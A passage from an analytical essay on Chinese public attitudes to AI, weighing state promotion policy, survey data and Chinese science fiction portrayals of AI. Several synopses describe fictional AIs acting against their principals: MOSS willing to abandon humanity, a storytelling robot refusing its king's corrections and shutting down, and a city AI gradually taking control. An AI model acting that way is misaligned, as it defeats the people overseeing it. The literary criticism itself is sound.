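By 2020 the policy had reversed. That August, the China Film Administration and the China Association for Science and Technology issued guidance with ten measures on scripts, production, screening and special effects. Xinhua's *China to further promote development of sci-fi films* (2020) presented the guidance as a way for the genre to drive growth in the film industry. The first priority was to study and implement "Xi Jinping Thought", according to a Variety report quoted by Boing Boing (2020). Films were also meant to "highlight Chinese values" and "raise the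 spirit of scientists". Guangming Daily (2020), a Party newspaper, mentioned tax relief, loans and a plan to recommend good science fiction films to schoolchildren, and called the films a long-term way to train scientific talent.

City governments also promote science fiction. A draft plan from Beijing's science authorities ties it to "new quality productive forces", Xi's phrase for growth based on advanced technology. A contest launched in the city in January 2026 offers prizes worth 6.65 million yuan, with a focus that year on games and practical applications, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Global Call for Entries for 4th Science Fiction Planet Competition* (2026).

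The science fiction industry's revenue rose by nearly 16% in 2025, but most of it comes from games and tourism. In Ferrario's breakdown, literature earned about five billion yuan, or 4% of the total. Officials who subsidise science fiction are therefore mostly supporting games and theme parks, and could meet all their revenue targets without affecting what novelists write about AI.

### A song that did not catch on

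State media tried to create an AI anthem at the beginning of 2026 by remaking Pu Shu's 1999 song "New Boy" as "New Bot", about AI and robots. In the original, Pu Shu mentions Windows 98 and Pentium computers and promises a future without suffering. The state broadcaster had the new version performed at its New Year gala on 31 December 2025, where humanoid robots did backflips and played the drums beside the dancers (CCTV, *Humanoid robots shine at CMG's New Year Gala*, 2026).

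The song the government promoted in 2026 did not become a hit, despite an eye-catching video. Asterisk reports that people kept listening to the original and commented that such an optimistic time would never come again. The original was also promotional, since Microsoft had hired Pu Shu to advertise Windows 98, but in 1999 the advertising matched the mood of many young people in the booming cities.

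One failed song is weak evidence, especially since remakes often fail. Robots did much better at the Spring Festival Gala in February, which reached 677 million viewers according to China Daily's *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views* (2026). Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) called the show a national showcase for humanoid robots, and the words "robot" and "technology" came up fairly often in online discussion of it. But families watch the gala every year whatever is on it, while they had to choose to play "New Bot".

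### Dangerous AI with official approval

*The Wandering Earth* is evidence that Chinese fiction does not closely follow government policy on AI. A government that promotes AI might be expected to discourage films in which AI is dangerous, but the authorities approved this one, in which an AI called MOSS is prepared to abandon everyone on Earth. In 2019 the film won a main prize at the Golden Rooster Awards, one of China's leading film awards, which had never before given a main prize to science fiction.

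In this case, the film-makers and the audience also moved before the officials did. The film, which features a frightening computer, came out in February 2019. The guidance followed 18 months later, and officials held up the film as a model. Shen (2020), in *China's authorities have new ideas for science fiction films with Chinese characteristics*, describes officials trying to work out how to repeat its success, while some experts doubted that state initiatives could produce better films.

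A defender of the state-and-growth account might reply that stories about frightening computers are consistent with policy. Xi has warned that AI must not "spiral out of control", and the State Council put risk warnings and emergency responses into the same plan that called for AI everywhere. A story in which AI gets out of hand and a capable government deals with it would suit both the promotion of AI and the warnings about it. This reply is plausible, but if the theory can attribute kind robots to the state's promotion of AI and murderous ones to its warnings, no portrayal of robots could count as evidence against it.

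More likely, officials care mainly about other parts of the story. The aims that Variety picked out of the 2020 guidance concern Chinese values, Chinese innovation and respect for scientists, and *The Wandering Earth* does well on all three. None of the aims concerns robots or AI. Ferrario points out that China leads the effort to save humanity in the two films, while the United States is reluctant to cooperate. With these parts of the story in place, the film-makers could portray MOSS more or less as they liked.

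A harder test would be a film in which the police use AI to watch everyone, the system works perfectly, and the heroes bring it down. *The Wandering Earth* does not show whether the censors would pass such a film, but the suspension of Lao Dongyan's account suggests that they would not. If so, censorship could explain a shortage of Chinese heroes who fight the security services, but it would not explain whether the computers in Chinese stories are friendly.

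## The view that the contrast with the West is exaggerated

The cultural account and the state-and-growth account offer different explanations of why China differs from the West. Sceptics question whether it does. They claim that Chinese science fiction is much like Western science fiction, and that many people in China are uneasy about AI and adopt it partly because they are uneasy.

The sceptics could be right about stories but wrong about attitudes, in which case Chinese and Western attitudes do differ, but fiction cannot be the reason. They could also be right only about attitudes. Chinese fiction may then be full of kind robots, but it has reassured people less than the polls suggest.

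### Four writers on "Chineseness"

In November 2020 the Berggruen Institute's centre at Peking University and the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence held an online seminar on AI in Chinese science fiction. The organisers asked four authors what makes Chinese science fiction written since the reforms of the late 1970s distinct from Western work. Not all of the authors accepted the premise that it is distinct.

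Xia Jia, who also teaches literature in Xi'an, said that there is no essential "Chineseness". She put the differences down to what China went through as it modernised. For example, poor and marginal groups played an active part in the Chinese revolution and learned to turn their weakness to advantage. Her answer is hard to reconcile with explanations that trace Chinese attitudes to Daoism, but it fits the state-and-growth account fairly well, since both start from recent history.

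Chen Qiufan said that his whole generation of Chinese authors began by imitating Western ones, and that their stories still belong to the Western tradition despite the occasional Chinese element. He often thinks about how to make his work more Chinese, but finds adding Chinese expressions and symbols laboured and superficial. He would rather imagine "a truly Chinese order of science and technology", which suggests he had not yet found one in the fiction around him.

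Baoshu partly disagreed. He saw many real differences, though he did not want Chineseness to become a rule that writers must follow. According to the Berggruen Institute summary, he said that Chinese authors since the reforms had deliberately combined science fiction with local traditions, and that their work often has a grand sense of history or draws on ideas such as lineage and filial piety, the duty children owe their parents. Fei Dao focused on subject matter, saying that foreign science fiction had long left China out of its imagined futures and that Chinese readers who became authors put their worries about their own country into the genre.

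Even if Baoshu is right, the differences he listed do little to support the cultural account, because a novel can span three dynasties, honour the hero's ancestors and still portray AI as a threat to humanity. None of the four is recorded as saying at the seminar that AI is friendlier in Chinese stories. Their remarks about AI itself were often gloomy, and British novelists could have made the same ones. Baoshu called AI that surpasses the human mind "other-worldly and dreadful". Fei Dao thought that humans and AI might find it extremely hard to trust each other if their values differed. Chen placed the subject in a line of stories about "us" and "them" that goes back to *Frankenstein*.

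Filial piety is the most promising of Baoshu's examples for defending the cultural account. Fei Dao compared humans and AI to parents and children, which might comfort readers who expect children to look after their parents. But he used the comparison to argue that humans are responsible for the values they teach AI, and his example of what they might teach it was MOSS's plan to abandon the people on Earth.

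The seminar is still modest evidence for the sceptics. Novelists have their own reasons to dislike being treated as representatives of a nation, and these four come from the literary end of the genre, where Western influence is probably strongest. None of them spoke for the web serials that reach far more people. Imitation is also better evidence of a genre's origins than of its later development, because an author can borrow a rebellious robot from an American film and give the story a different ending.

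### Layoffs and the "last bus"

Zilan Qian makes the fullest case for the claim about feelings in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems* (2026), the Asterisk essay that described people queuing to have the OpenClaw agent installed. Qian asks why a country with so many unemployed young people embraces a technology it expects to destroy more jobs, and looks for the answer in the late 1990s.

China had built its state companies for a planned economy, and many lost money once they had to compete. In 1997 the government decided to consolidate the strategic ones and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. The north-east suffered most. In Tiexi, a factory district in the city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were out of work by the end of the decade.

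These workers lost much more than their wages, because state employers also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare. The government offered retraining, tax breaks and small loans, but there was too little money and some of it never arrived. One official embezzled the subsidies of 556 laid-off workers.

Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Some people were getting rich while others lost everything, and it was tempting to put the difference down to character. Villagers in the north-eastern province of Liaoning told the anthropologist Xiang Biao that they looked down on neighbours who had failed to find work abroad, since other people had managed it. The authorities encouraged this thinking by presenting the reforms as inevitable and urging people to seize new opportunities.

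People who accept all this will conclude that nobody can stop a big change and that nobody will help those who miss it. Xiang calls the result a "last bus" mentality. Each opportunity looks like the final one, so people rush for it without being sure where it leads, and then rush for the next. Around the turn of the century people rushed to learn English, and tens of thousands gathered in stadiums to scream English phrases. Later they rushed to learn coding. In 2023, according to Qian, more than 250,000 people paid for rudimentary AI courses because they were terrified of becoming obsolete.

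Qian concludes that this fear can easily look like enthusiasm in polls. When Chinese respondents call AI beneficial, they may mean what people meant when they called English beneficial, that they couldn't risk being without it, even if they seldom used it. Americans who want to regulate or pause AI believe that someone can still control how it develops, whereas Chinese workers in the 1990s had no say in what happened to them. The two publics could therefore be about equally afraid and differ mainly in whether they think objecting would make a difference.

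Some Chinese workers do talk like this. *Sink or swim* (The Star, 2026) quotes Joshua Zhang, a 40-year-old software tester who regularly uses his company's own AI models, as saying that "worrying is useless" because replacement is inevitable, if not in three years then in five or ten. He has good reason to expect it. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes a Beijing programmer whose boss asked him whether AI could soon take over coding jobs. Two weeks later, the company laid him off along with about 160 colleagues.

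The history explains some people's attitudes better than others'. The north-east had only about 8.5% of China's population in 2000, and people who made money in the Delta in the 1990s learned that they could benefit from change. Qian accepts that many who did well in that decade are probably sincere in their enthusiasm. A 25-year-old remembers neither the layoffs nor the boom. Qian therefore has to assume that the fear spread beyond the north-east and passed from parents to children.

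### The 95% and the 49%

Qian's most striking evidence is the 95% of Chinese respondents who are willing to accept AI and the 49% who believe it will replace jobs. It is unclear which survey these figures come from. The closest match for the 95% is the 92% who "accept or approve of AI" in University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), which summarizes the Chinese results from the 47-country KPMG survey.

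*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the full report on the same survey, counts everyone who accepts AI at least "moderately" in that 92%, and describes moderate acceptance as a sign of ambivalence. The figure could therefore include people who are resigned to AI as well as people who are enthusiastic about it. This supports Qian's complaint that the usual questions are too crude to tell the two apart.

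The 49% is plausible too. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reported that about half of adult internet users in China agree that AI might replace their jobs, about the same share as in the United States. This is probably the best single result for the sceptics, because the well-known gap between the two countries nearly disappears when people are asked about losing their own jobs.

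If Qian's two figures come from the same respondents, at least 44% of them accept AI and also expect it to replace jobs. But at least 46% accept AI without expecting it to replace jobs, so fear of replacement cannot explain their acceptance. The figures also don't show that the first group accepts AI because of that fear. People in that group may think AI will do more good than harm even with the layoffs.

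### A gap that keeps coming back

Different pollsters keep finding the gap with differently worded questions, which is the biggest problem for the sceptical account. Qian quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents and less than 45% of Americans see AI as more beneficial than harmful. Qian suggests that people who answer this way may be thinking of the nation, just as an economist can call the layoffs of the 1990s necessary surgery. However, the researchers from Melbourne and KPMG asked how the benefits compared with the risks "for you personally", and Chinese respondents were still about twice as likely as Americans to say the benefits were greater.

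The same researchers asked about hope and worry separately, which should have brought out any hidden fear. Over 80% of the Chinese respondents felt optimistic and excited, but only 43% felt worried, compared with 64% across the richer countries. Fewer than half of respondents were worried in only three of the 47 countries. Qian could reply that people who are afraid of being left behind aren't really worried about AI, because the threat is the colleague who learns to use it first. This is fair, but it means that answers to the standard question about worry cannot count against the theory, so its supporters need to find another question that could test it.

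People in Nigeria, India and Egypt are also very positive about AI, and they did not go through China's layoffs. The fear of being left behind isn't unique to China either. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 56% of employees in emerging economies worried about being left behind if they did not use AI, against 42% in advanced ones. That fear may well contribute to enthusiasm for AI in many places, but the layoffs in Shenyang can explain only part of that enthusiasm.

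The last-bus argument is also mainly about jobs and status. If Qian is right, Chinese and American feelings about unemployment are more alike than they seem, but the two publics could still differ widely on loss of control or existential risk. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* also argues that ordinary people in both countries are beginning to connect AI with the powerful interests behind it, although it predicts that the politics will develop differently in each.

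### Telling enthusiasm from anxious adoption

Survey results by level of education are evidence against the idea that fear of replacement makes people embrace AI. *中国公民对人工智能的认知及态度分析* (Tang, Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a national survey of about 15,000 people, found that 47% of those who had gone no further than primary school thought AI could replace them, compared with 34% of university graduates. But only 70% of the least educated wanted AI to become a bigger part of work and life, compared with 82% of graduates.

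The results by age give Qian's view more support. People in their sixties were the most likely to expect AI to take over their occupation, at 56.5%. Of this group, 34% strongly agreed that AI is a good thing because it helps with work and chores, compared with 20% of those under 30. They were between about 34 and 43 in 1998, so they remember the layoffs well. But many of them have retired, and it is easier to approve of AI when you no longer have a job to lose to it.

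*认知与赋能* (Yang and Zhang 2024) compared surveys of Chinese city-dwellers from 2019 and 2023, with agreement scored out of 100. Among people over 35, anxiety about failing to keep up with technology rose from 46.6 to 54.7, while optimism about AI fell from 74.3 to 64.6. Younger people's scores moved in the same directions. If the optimism were mostly an expression of this anxiety, the two should have risen together. The results also show that Chinese respondents will admit to this anxiety when asked.

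It would also help to know how people use AI when their careers are not at stake. The social app Soul polled nearly 3,500 young Chinese people, and about a third were willing to make friends with a chatbot, according to Sixth Tone's *Young Chinese Have Almost No Concerns About AI, Survey Finds*. People don't need a chatbot friend to keep their jobs, so this looks like real liking, although users of a social app may be unusually open to the idea. Over half of the respondents were making money with generative AI or planned to, which could reflect either ambition or fear.

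Researchers could also compare regions. If the layoffs still affect people's attitudes, people in Liaoning should be more anxious about keeping up than people of the same age, education and income in the Pearl River Delta, but just as quick to adopt AI.

It would be most useful to ask respondents whether they would want AI to develop more slowly if it slowed down for everyone. Most enthusiasts would probably say no, but people who use AI only to keep up with their colleagues would probably say yes, because a general slowdown would not leave them further behind.

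## How Chinese novels and short stories portray dangerous AI

All three accounts depend on what Chinese stories contain, yet their supporters tend to cite the same few titles. Defenders of the cultural account favour children's books from before 1980, while sceptics favour authors who grew up on Western imports. Going through the better-known works in order of date gives a fairer picture, provided one asks where the danger in each comes from, who ends it and what happens to the AI.

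Wu Yan and Feng Zhang, two scholars at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, have traced how Chinese science fiction changed. Wu covers the years up to the early reforms, and Zhang, who also writes as Sanfeng, covers recent fiction. Both spoke at the Berggruen Institute's 2020 seminar and contributed to *Imagining AI* (2023), a book about how different countries picture intelligent machines.

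### From servants to a robot wife, 1978 to 1983

Ye Yonglie's *Little Smarty Travels to the Future*, published in 1978, is the clearest example of AI as a helper. Its household robot, Iron Egg, never causes any trouble. Iron Egg is the best-known friendly robot of the revival, but Ye wrote the book in 1961, so the robot belongs with the obedient servants of the earlier period. According to Wu, writers in that period barely distinguished between computers, robots and AI.

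Some Chinese writers in the 1960s were curious about how intelligent machines would work. Xiao Jianheng's "A Strange Robot Dog" drew on cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things use feedback to control themselves, according to *Integrating Humans with Machines*. Cybernetics became widely known in China only twenty years later. "Brain Broadcasting Station", which a children's newspaper printed in February 1963, imagined information flowing freely between people and machines.

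Wu also singles out Xiao's work after 1978 for exploring algorithms, machine learning and situational awareness, a machine's grasp of its circumstances. A servant that learns is harder to predict than Iron Egg. Once writers had imagined such a servant, it was natural to ask what moral code it should follow.

Wei Yahua's story "I Decide to Divorce My Robot Wife" appeared in the magazine *Beijing Literature* in January 1981. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Wei Yahua*, the story is set in a world where overpopulation has forced most men to settle for an android instead of a real wife. The hero, a scientist, chooses Lili, a submissive "traditional Chinese model". She follows his orders so exactly that she accidentally destroys his priceless research papers.

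Lili has no wishes of her own in this story, and a more obedient robot would have done no better. The problem is the gap between what her husband tells her to do and what he wants. Wei presented the story as showing flaws in the American writer Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, under which robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Chinese science fiction was still supposed to teach real science, and pretending that Western scientists had adopted the laws as their creed gave Wei a lesson to teach.

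His other target was men who want a wife like Lili. Hua Li, a scholar of Chinese literature, told Domino Theory in *The Robotics of Liberation and Control* that the hero wants a divorce because his wife is too perfect and too obedient. Li reads the story as attacking the patriarchal ideal of a wife and expressing some unease about giving machines a role in the family. Readers who laughed at the husband were not necessarily worried about AI.

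In the sequel, "Dream of a Soft Country" (1982), the husband orders Lili to educate herself. She reads the history of feminism, concludes that he is a chauvinist boor and demands a divorce of her own. Most of the story takes place in court, where the couple argue about her programming. Their arguments draw more on China's new Marriage Law than on science fiction. The law gave husbands and wives equal status and let either go straight to court for a divorce.

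Lili now has aims that her owner never intended, and she got them by carrying out his order. To him this is a loss of control, while to her it is the end of a bad marriage. Wei has her argue against him in front of a judge, and most readers today would probably want her to win.

Critics singled out both stories during a backlash against science fiction in 1982, a year before the campaign that ended the revival, and read them as a subversive attack on Chinese society. They objected to Wei's treatment of marriage and the law, not to the dangerous machines.

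### Copied minds and a country run by a network, 1984 to 2010

Wu says that AI stories multiplied and became more varied after 1984, and that those written between then and 2000 deserve more study. One of the strangest is *China 2185*, which Liu Cixin wrote in 1989, long before *The Three-Body Problem*. No publisher ever released it, but it circulates online.

In the novel, a young engineer scans the preserved brain of Mao Zedong and the brains of several other dead people, and revives their minds inside the computer network. An ordinary old man's mind then copies itself over and over. The copies set up their own state inside the network and rise against the living, whose society has become too modern for them. The government, led by a young woman, ends the rebellion by shutting the network down.

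This is a story about loss of control, with an uprising and an emergency shutdown. The rebels are human minds, not machines that an engineer gave bad goals, and they have the grievances of old people who dislike what the young have done to the country. Liu's digital Mao does not lead them. A reader could finish the book more worried about the past's hold on the present than about computers, and reassured that a government able to shut the system down can defeat an uprising.

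Chen Lan's 1997 story, in which computer life-forms take over the network, has a more alien enemy. The two stories show that Chinese authors were imagining revolts inside computer networks well before the current enthusiasm for AI.

Han Song works for Xinhua by day and writes some of China's darkest science fiction at night. His novel *Fire Star over America*, first published in 2000, is set in 2066. Its plot is hard to follow, even compared with Han's other work, and *Social criticism in Han Song's science fiction* (Tempelaar, 2018) describes it at length.

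America has cut itself off from the world and is falling apart. China is the only superpower, and a conscious AI called Armando, which has merged with the internet, manages every aspect of Chinese life. People spend most of their time in Armando's virtual world and visit the real one for leisure. They commit no crimes and never divorce. They live to 120 and then choose euthanasia so that they don't burden the nation. The narrator, 16-year-old Tang Long, was born from a test tube, and the government assigned him parents. He plays the board game Go because Armando decided from his DNA that this was his purpose in life.

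Tang is in New York for the world championship when the dam protecting the city breaks. Armando malfunctions at the same time, so the team cannot reach anyone outside. Terrorists then destroy the World Trade Center, where the team is trapped, and Tang barely escapes. He drifts north with a gang of orphans who hope to find a device that predicts the future. Meanwhile, Armando collapses completely. The orphans find the device, but nobody knows how to use it, and they suspect it needed Armando.

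Tang later ends up in the second American Civil War, where he loses his gift for Go and discovers that he is good at killing and enjoys it. Tempelaar reports that the science fiction writer Fei Dao sees Go as a harmless imitation of war that stands for Armando's control over people. Playing Go had suppressed a violent side that Tang did not know he had.

Armando causes a disaster by breaking down, not by turning on anyone, after people have handed over so much to it that they cannot manage without it. It is unclear whether this counts as loss of control, since a broken system is hardly pursuing anything against human interests. But the network had chosen people's work, parents and pleasures, and they could not have overruled it even while it was running.

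No one ends the danger. Han includes notes of meetings at which Chinese leaders try to deal with the chaos, but they concentrate on helping America, and the reader learns almost nothing about how people in China coped. When Tang reaches Shanghai, he is no longer sure that he ever went to America, so he may never have left Armando.

The book can be read as patriotic, since America collapses through nepotism, racism and protectionism while China becomes the best country in the world. Tempelaar thinks it may also satirize the Chinese government's wish for complete control, in a style obscure enough to hide the criticism. Nummi (2022), in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*, points out another dark joke, in which aliens arrive and declare China the land of promise, using a phrase that is also a euphemism for a cemetery. Mingwei Song's essay *A Topology of Hope*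 (2021) treats this mix of utopian dreams and dystopian doubts as a feature of contemporary Chinese science fiction more widely. The mix makes it hard to say whether the AI in a book like Han's is a helper or a danger, and Armando is so dangerous when it fails because it is such a good helper.

### Machines that learn

In Feng Zhang's account of the fiction since about 2010, Chinese writers were quick to notice a change in AI research. Early researchers mostly tried to write intelligence down as logical rules. Connectionism, in which neural networks loosely modelled on brain cells learn from examples, gradually became the dominant approach. Xia Jia in "Let's Have a Talk", Hao Jingfang in "Where Are You", Chen Qiufan in "Image Builder" and Mu Ming in "Forging Dreams" all look for the origins of a machine's soul or consciousness, often in algorithms based on neural networks.

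The change gave authors a different kind of failure to write about, in which a robot has taught itself and its builders may not know what it has learned. If a robot runs on written rules instead, the plot can depend on a loophole, as Wei's does.

Fei Dao's fairy tale about this problem appears in full in English in *The Storytelling Robot* (Fei Dao and Ash, 2025). A king who cares only for stories has scientists build a robot to tell them. When it runs out of stories, they teach it to invent new ones. It works out scientific laws of storytelling so complex that nobody else can understand them. The delighted king orders it to tell him only the most marvellous tales.

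One night the king demands the most marvellous story in the world. The robot begins to describe an invincible army attacking an unbreakable wall, but stops just as the two meet. It has found two endings that score exactly the same, and cannot tell which is better. The king tells it to give both, but it refuses because he had earlier instructed it to tell a single perfect story. When he orders it to carry on with either ending, it shuts down.

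The scientists get it working again by morning but advise the king not to give it contradictory orders. They cannot delete the old order without losing all the stories. The robot also seems to have acquired a deeply held belief, and they don't know how. One of them tries to flatter the king by saying that under his training the robot has gone far beyond their understanding, but the king calls them useless idiots.

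The worst anyone suffers is a sleepless night, but the king can no longer correct his machine because it is loyal to his first order. He and the robot eventually become friends of a sort. He tells it that the story needs no ending, then dies just as it has thought of a third one. His son prefers sports, so the scientists wipe the robot's memory and put it in a museum. By then the reader probably feels sorry for the robot, which had said that it could suffer. Another of Fei Dao's fables, "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales", interests Nummi for a similar reason, as a story about AI that nobody can explain.

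Chen Qiufan gave the same difficulty a realistic setting in *AI 2041* (2021), a book of ten stories with commentaries by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who used to run Google in China. In "The Golden Elephant", a family in Mumbai signs up for an insurance scheme in which an AI lowers the premium when they behave well. The premium rises whenever the daughter, Nayana, gets closer to Sahej, a boy from a caste that other Indians have long treated as untouchable. The AI was instructed to reduce risk, not to discriminate by caste, but it learned from the data that people like Sahej have harder lives.

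This kind of harm already happens, and both the order given to the AI and the society that produced the data are to blame. The AI also does some of what the family wanted, getting them to drink less and drive more carefully. The story gives readers good reason to ask what an insurance company is measuring, but no reason to fear a robot revolt.

### Robots at home and people without jobs

Feng Zhang also wants authors to write about the near future, and about the emotional and ethical conflicts that AI causes in ordinary life. In 2020 he thought the public was fearful, and he hoped that science fiction could soothe people while staying a step ahead of science. His example of a hopeful future shared by humans and AI was a Japanese book, Hiroshi Yamamoto's *The Stories of Ibis*, although we would expect plenty of Chinese examples if the cultural account were right.

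Xia Jia has written some of the best candidates for Chinese stories that portray AI favorably. In "Tongtong's Summer" (2014), a girl's grandfather moves in with her family after hurting his leg, and her father brings home a robot called Ah Fu to look after him. Nathaniel Isaacson, a scholar of Chinese popular culture, described it to Domino Theory as a story about a robot that enables the young to care for their grandparents. That description is accurate, but it leaves out that a young man operates Ah Fu remotely. The grandfather later uses the same technology to help other old people. The story portrays robots warmly but contains hardly any AI, and readers who love Ah Fu may like the idea of a person controlling the robot.

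In Xia Jia's "Goodnight, Melancholy" (2017), the threat to the main character is her depression, and the robots try to help her. A therapist encourages her to use an emotional support robot named Lindy, a child's stuffed rabbit that is too shy to speak at first. She takes Lindy for scheduled walks so that she has to leave her flat. Writing Atlas' *Goodnight, Melancholy* adds that when she falls ill, the building supervisor sends another robot, which cooks soup that brings back memories of her painful childhood. Xia also writes about the life of Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer.

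A domestic story by Tang Fei, which Hua Li described to Domino Theory, is less comforting. An AI runs the whole household and frees the wife from housework, but only her husband can configure it, so he remains in charge even though the machine works as designed. Ye's robot Iron Egg also took over the housework in 1978, but no one asked who gave it instructions.

The other is Hao Jingfang's "The Question of Love", about a family with an AI housekeeper and an attack whose facts are unclear. *Automated Care in a Domestic Space* points out that most Chinese stories about automated housework have a male owner and a female robot, as Wei's do, whereas Hao's housekeeper is male. The mystery also makes the reader uncomfortable, because it is tempting to decide at once whether to suspect the injured person or the machine.

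"The Job Savior", a story in *AI 2041*, is about unemployment. The state introduces a universal basic income but repeals it after depression and drug addiction spread among people with nothing to do. Displaced workers then get pretend jobs in a virtual world. In a hostile review, *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, Hernandez finds this chilling in a book that promises a radiant future. "Quantum Genocide", in the same collection, is about misuse of AI. An embittered scientist uses stolen cryptocurrency to pay for drones that hunt down powerful people.

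Chen says he and Lee wanted to show AI changing people and society for the better, without ignoring its faults. Hernandez replies that other writers could have turned the same plots into dystopias. This is a fair point, and it suggests how Chinese fiction could be full of frightening events and still leave readers hopeful, because somebody copes with the events and AI remains part of society.

Virginia Conn is more critical of such books. She told Domino Theory that stories about near-term technology help make technology companies' products seem normal, and Lee has large investments in several of the technologies in *AI 2041*. She thinks even stories that criticise a technology have this effect, because they foster a sense that it is "going to be there regardless of our individual responses to it." If she is right, a reader could finish "The Job Savior" liking AI no more than before but more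 convinced that resistance is pointless. That would support Qian's theory of the last bus better than the idea that fiction makes people trust machines.

Chen's other work does not obviously promote AI either. In *人工智能时代的科学反思与灵魂拯救*, an article on Chen's collection *The Algorithms for Life*, the literary scholar Zhao Yao argues that Chen is less interested in dramatising the threat from AI than in what direction people should take under its influence, good or bad.

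### Superintelligence as a mother, 2025 and 2026

AI has recently become a bigger subject for novelists. Peng Chao, who teaches literature in Beijing, surveyed the science fiction novels published in 2023 in *2023年度中文长篇科幻小说创作综述* (2024). Virtual worlds were still the fashionable theme, but AI was a new area of growth, with major novels of a kind rare in recent years. Peng also found more books about China's own advanced technology, which he took as a sign of cultural confidence. He warned against low-quality repetition.

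The most prominent new example is Wang Jinkang's *行歌三叠*, which won first place among the novels at the Science Fiction Planet competition in March 2026. A superintelligence called Big Mama has built a perfect world where humans live in comfort but gradually lose their drive and their sense that life has meaning. Ge Liang, a time traveller, goes back 300 years, but his machine fails and leaves him as a "quantum ghost", able to watch the world while nobody can perceive him. He wants to keep his memories of loving his wife.

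Peng reviewed the book in a Chinese science newspaper under the headline *当AI安排好一切，人类会幸福吗* ("Will people be happy once AI has arranged everything?", 2026). He compares Big Mama's charges with the helpless passengers in the American film *WALL-E*, and sees a warning about recommendation algorithms, mass surveillance and automated decisions. He asks whether people would trade freedom and uncertainty for a carefree life that might feel empty.

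Big Mama resembles Armando, except that its people suffer because it works, rather than when it breaks down. It is a helper in every sense that matters to the cultural account, yet it takes away what makes people's lives their own. The prize matters too, because the judges of a competition that Beijing promotes gave first place to a novel in which a flawless AI is bad for humanity, and officials who want AI everywhere can evidently tolerate that choice.

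Authors also often write about people handing over power a little at a time. "Zhurong on Mars", a story by Regina Kanyu Wang published by Urbanomic, opens with a city's AI left alone on the planet after the humans have gone. The story then describes how Zhurong came to run the city, though it never asked to and no one ever decided to put it in charge of everything. At first it only coordinated the city's air, water and supplies. It always met its quotas early, so people gave it control of the traffic, then the climate, then the choice of music and scents in public places. Every new job came with more computing power, which made it better at the next one.

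At a forum on 28 March 2026, Liu Cixin forecast almost the same process that three or four of the stories above describe. According to the published discussion, *现实的引力与想象的边界*, he expected people to first give AI repetitive work and unimportant powers. AI would then move into more important decisions, and finally take over a large part of human work, perhaps most of it.

Younger protagonists often get along better with technology. In *当代中国科幻小说的青春叙事及其诗学精神流变* (2026), the literary scholar Zhan Ling found that coming-of-age science fiction has moved since the start of the century from heroes who learn to fight back towards heroes who learn to listen to themselves and understand daily life. Zhan thinks this reflects a change in how writers see the relationship between people and technology, from conflict to coexistence. This is the best recent evidence from print fiction for the cultural account,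 although it concerns technology in general, and a hero may coexist with a machine that is still dangerous.

Writers are finding it difficult to keep up with real technology. Baoshu told China Daily in October 2025 that it often outpaces stories set in the near future. The newspaper also described a story by an author named Wang in which the writing profession is almost extinct and a troubled protagonist finds meaning in practising it. In *The AI Story Is Not Done*, Xia Jia addresses a writer who is a week late with a story about AI and has written only scraps.

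### Ten works compared

Few of the works above feature machines with hostile aims of their own, but this does not show that such machines are uncommon in Chinese fiction, because scholars and translators prefer subtle stories to ordinary tales of killer computers. SHINE's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future* reports that AI is sometimes a powerful destroyer and sometimes an innocent creature in *Artificial Gods*, a collection of 14 stories by 12 Chinese authors that includes Jiang Bo's "Gate of the Machines". Conn may well be right that robot uprisings are rarer in Chinese stories than in American ones, but confirming this would require a count of ordinary magazine fiction.

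Liu Weijia, the editor of *Artificial Gods*, recalled that many people dismissed the threat from AI as groundless until 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated famous Go masters. Chinese authors had been writing about dangerous AI for decades by then, so if Liu is right, AlphaGo's victories alarmed people more than those stories had.

The endings give little sign that Chinese fiction teaches readers to rely on the authorities. A government defeats the danger only in *China 2185*, which no one would publish. The leaders in Han's story hold meetings but don't defeat it. In most of the other stories, a husband, a patient or a family has to deal with the problem at home.

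Almost no characters respond by giving up AI, either. Yuan Feng argues in *Beyond poetic nostalgia* that people can judge technology without longing for an innocent past, and cites Liu Cixin, Han Song, Chen Qiufan and Mu Ming as writers whose fiction can help them do so. Most of the works in the table fit this argument. Their characters want a better machine, a better husband or a reason to get up in the morning, and very few want to go back to a world without AI.

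| Work | Is AI a helper or a danger? | Where the danger comes from | Who responds, and what happens to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye Yonglie, *Little Smarty Travels to the Future* (1978) | Helper | No danger | The robot keeps doing the chores |
| Wei Yahua, "I Decide to Divorce My Robot Wife" (1981) | Both | Orders that the robot follows too literally | Her husband decides to divorce her |
| Wei Yahua, "Dream of a Soft Country" (1982) | Both | Aims she acquires after her husband orders her to study | She takes him to court |
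| Liu Cixin, *China 2185* (1989) | Danger | Copied human minds with old grievances | The government shuts down the network |
| Han Song, *Fire Star over America* (2000) | Both | A whole country's dependence on one system | Nobody stops the collapse, and Tang may still be inside the network |
| Fei Dao, "The Storytelling Robot" (2013) | Mostly helper | Contradictory orders and a mind nobody understands | Scientists wipe its memory and put it in a museum |
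| Xia Jia, "Tongtong's Summer" (2014) | Helper, with a person at the controls | Old age and loneliness | Old people use the robots to help one another |
| Xia Jia, "Goodnight, Melancholy" (2017) | Helper | The woman's depression | The robot helps her recover |
| Chen Qiufan, "The Job Savior" (2021) | Both | Lost jobs and failed attempts to replace them | Displaced workers get pretend jobs, and AI stays |
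| Wang Jinkang, *行歌三叠* (2026) | Both | Care so complete that people lose their purpose | A time traveller clings to his memories of love |

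## AI and technology in Chinese web fiction

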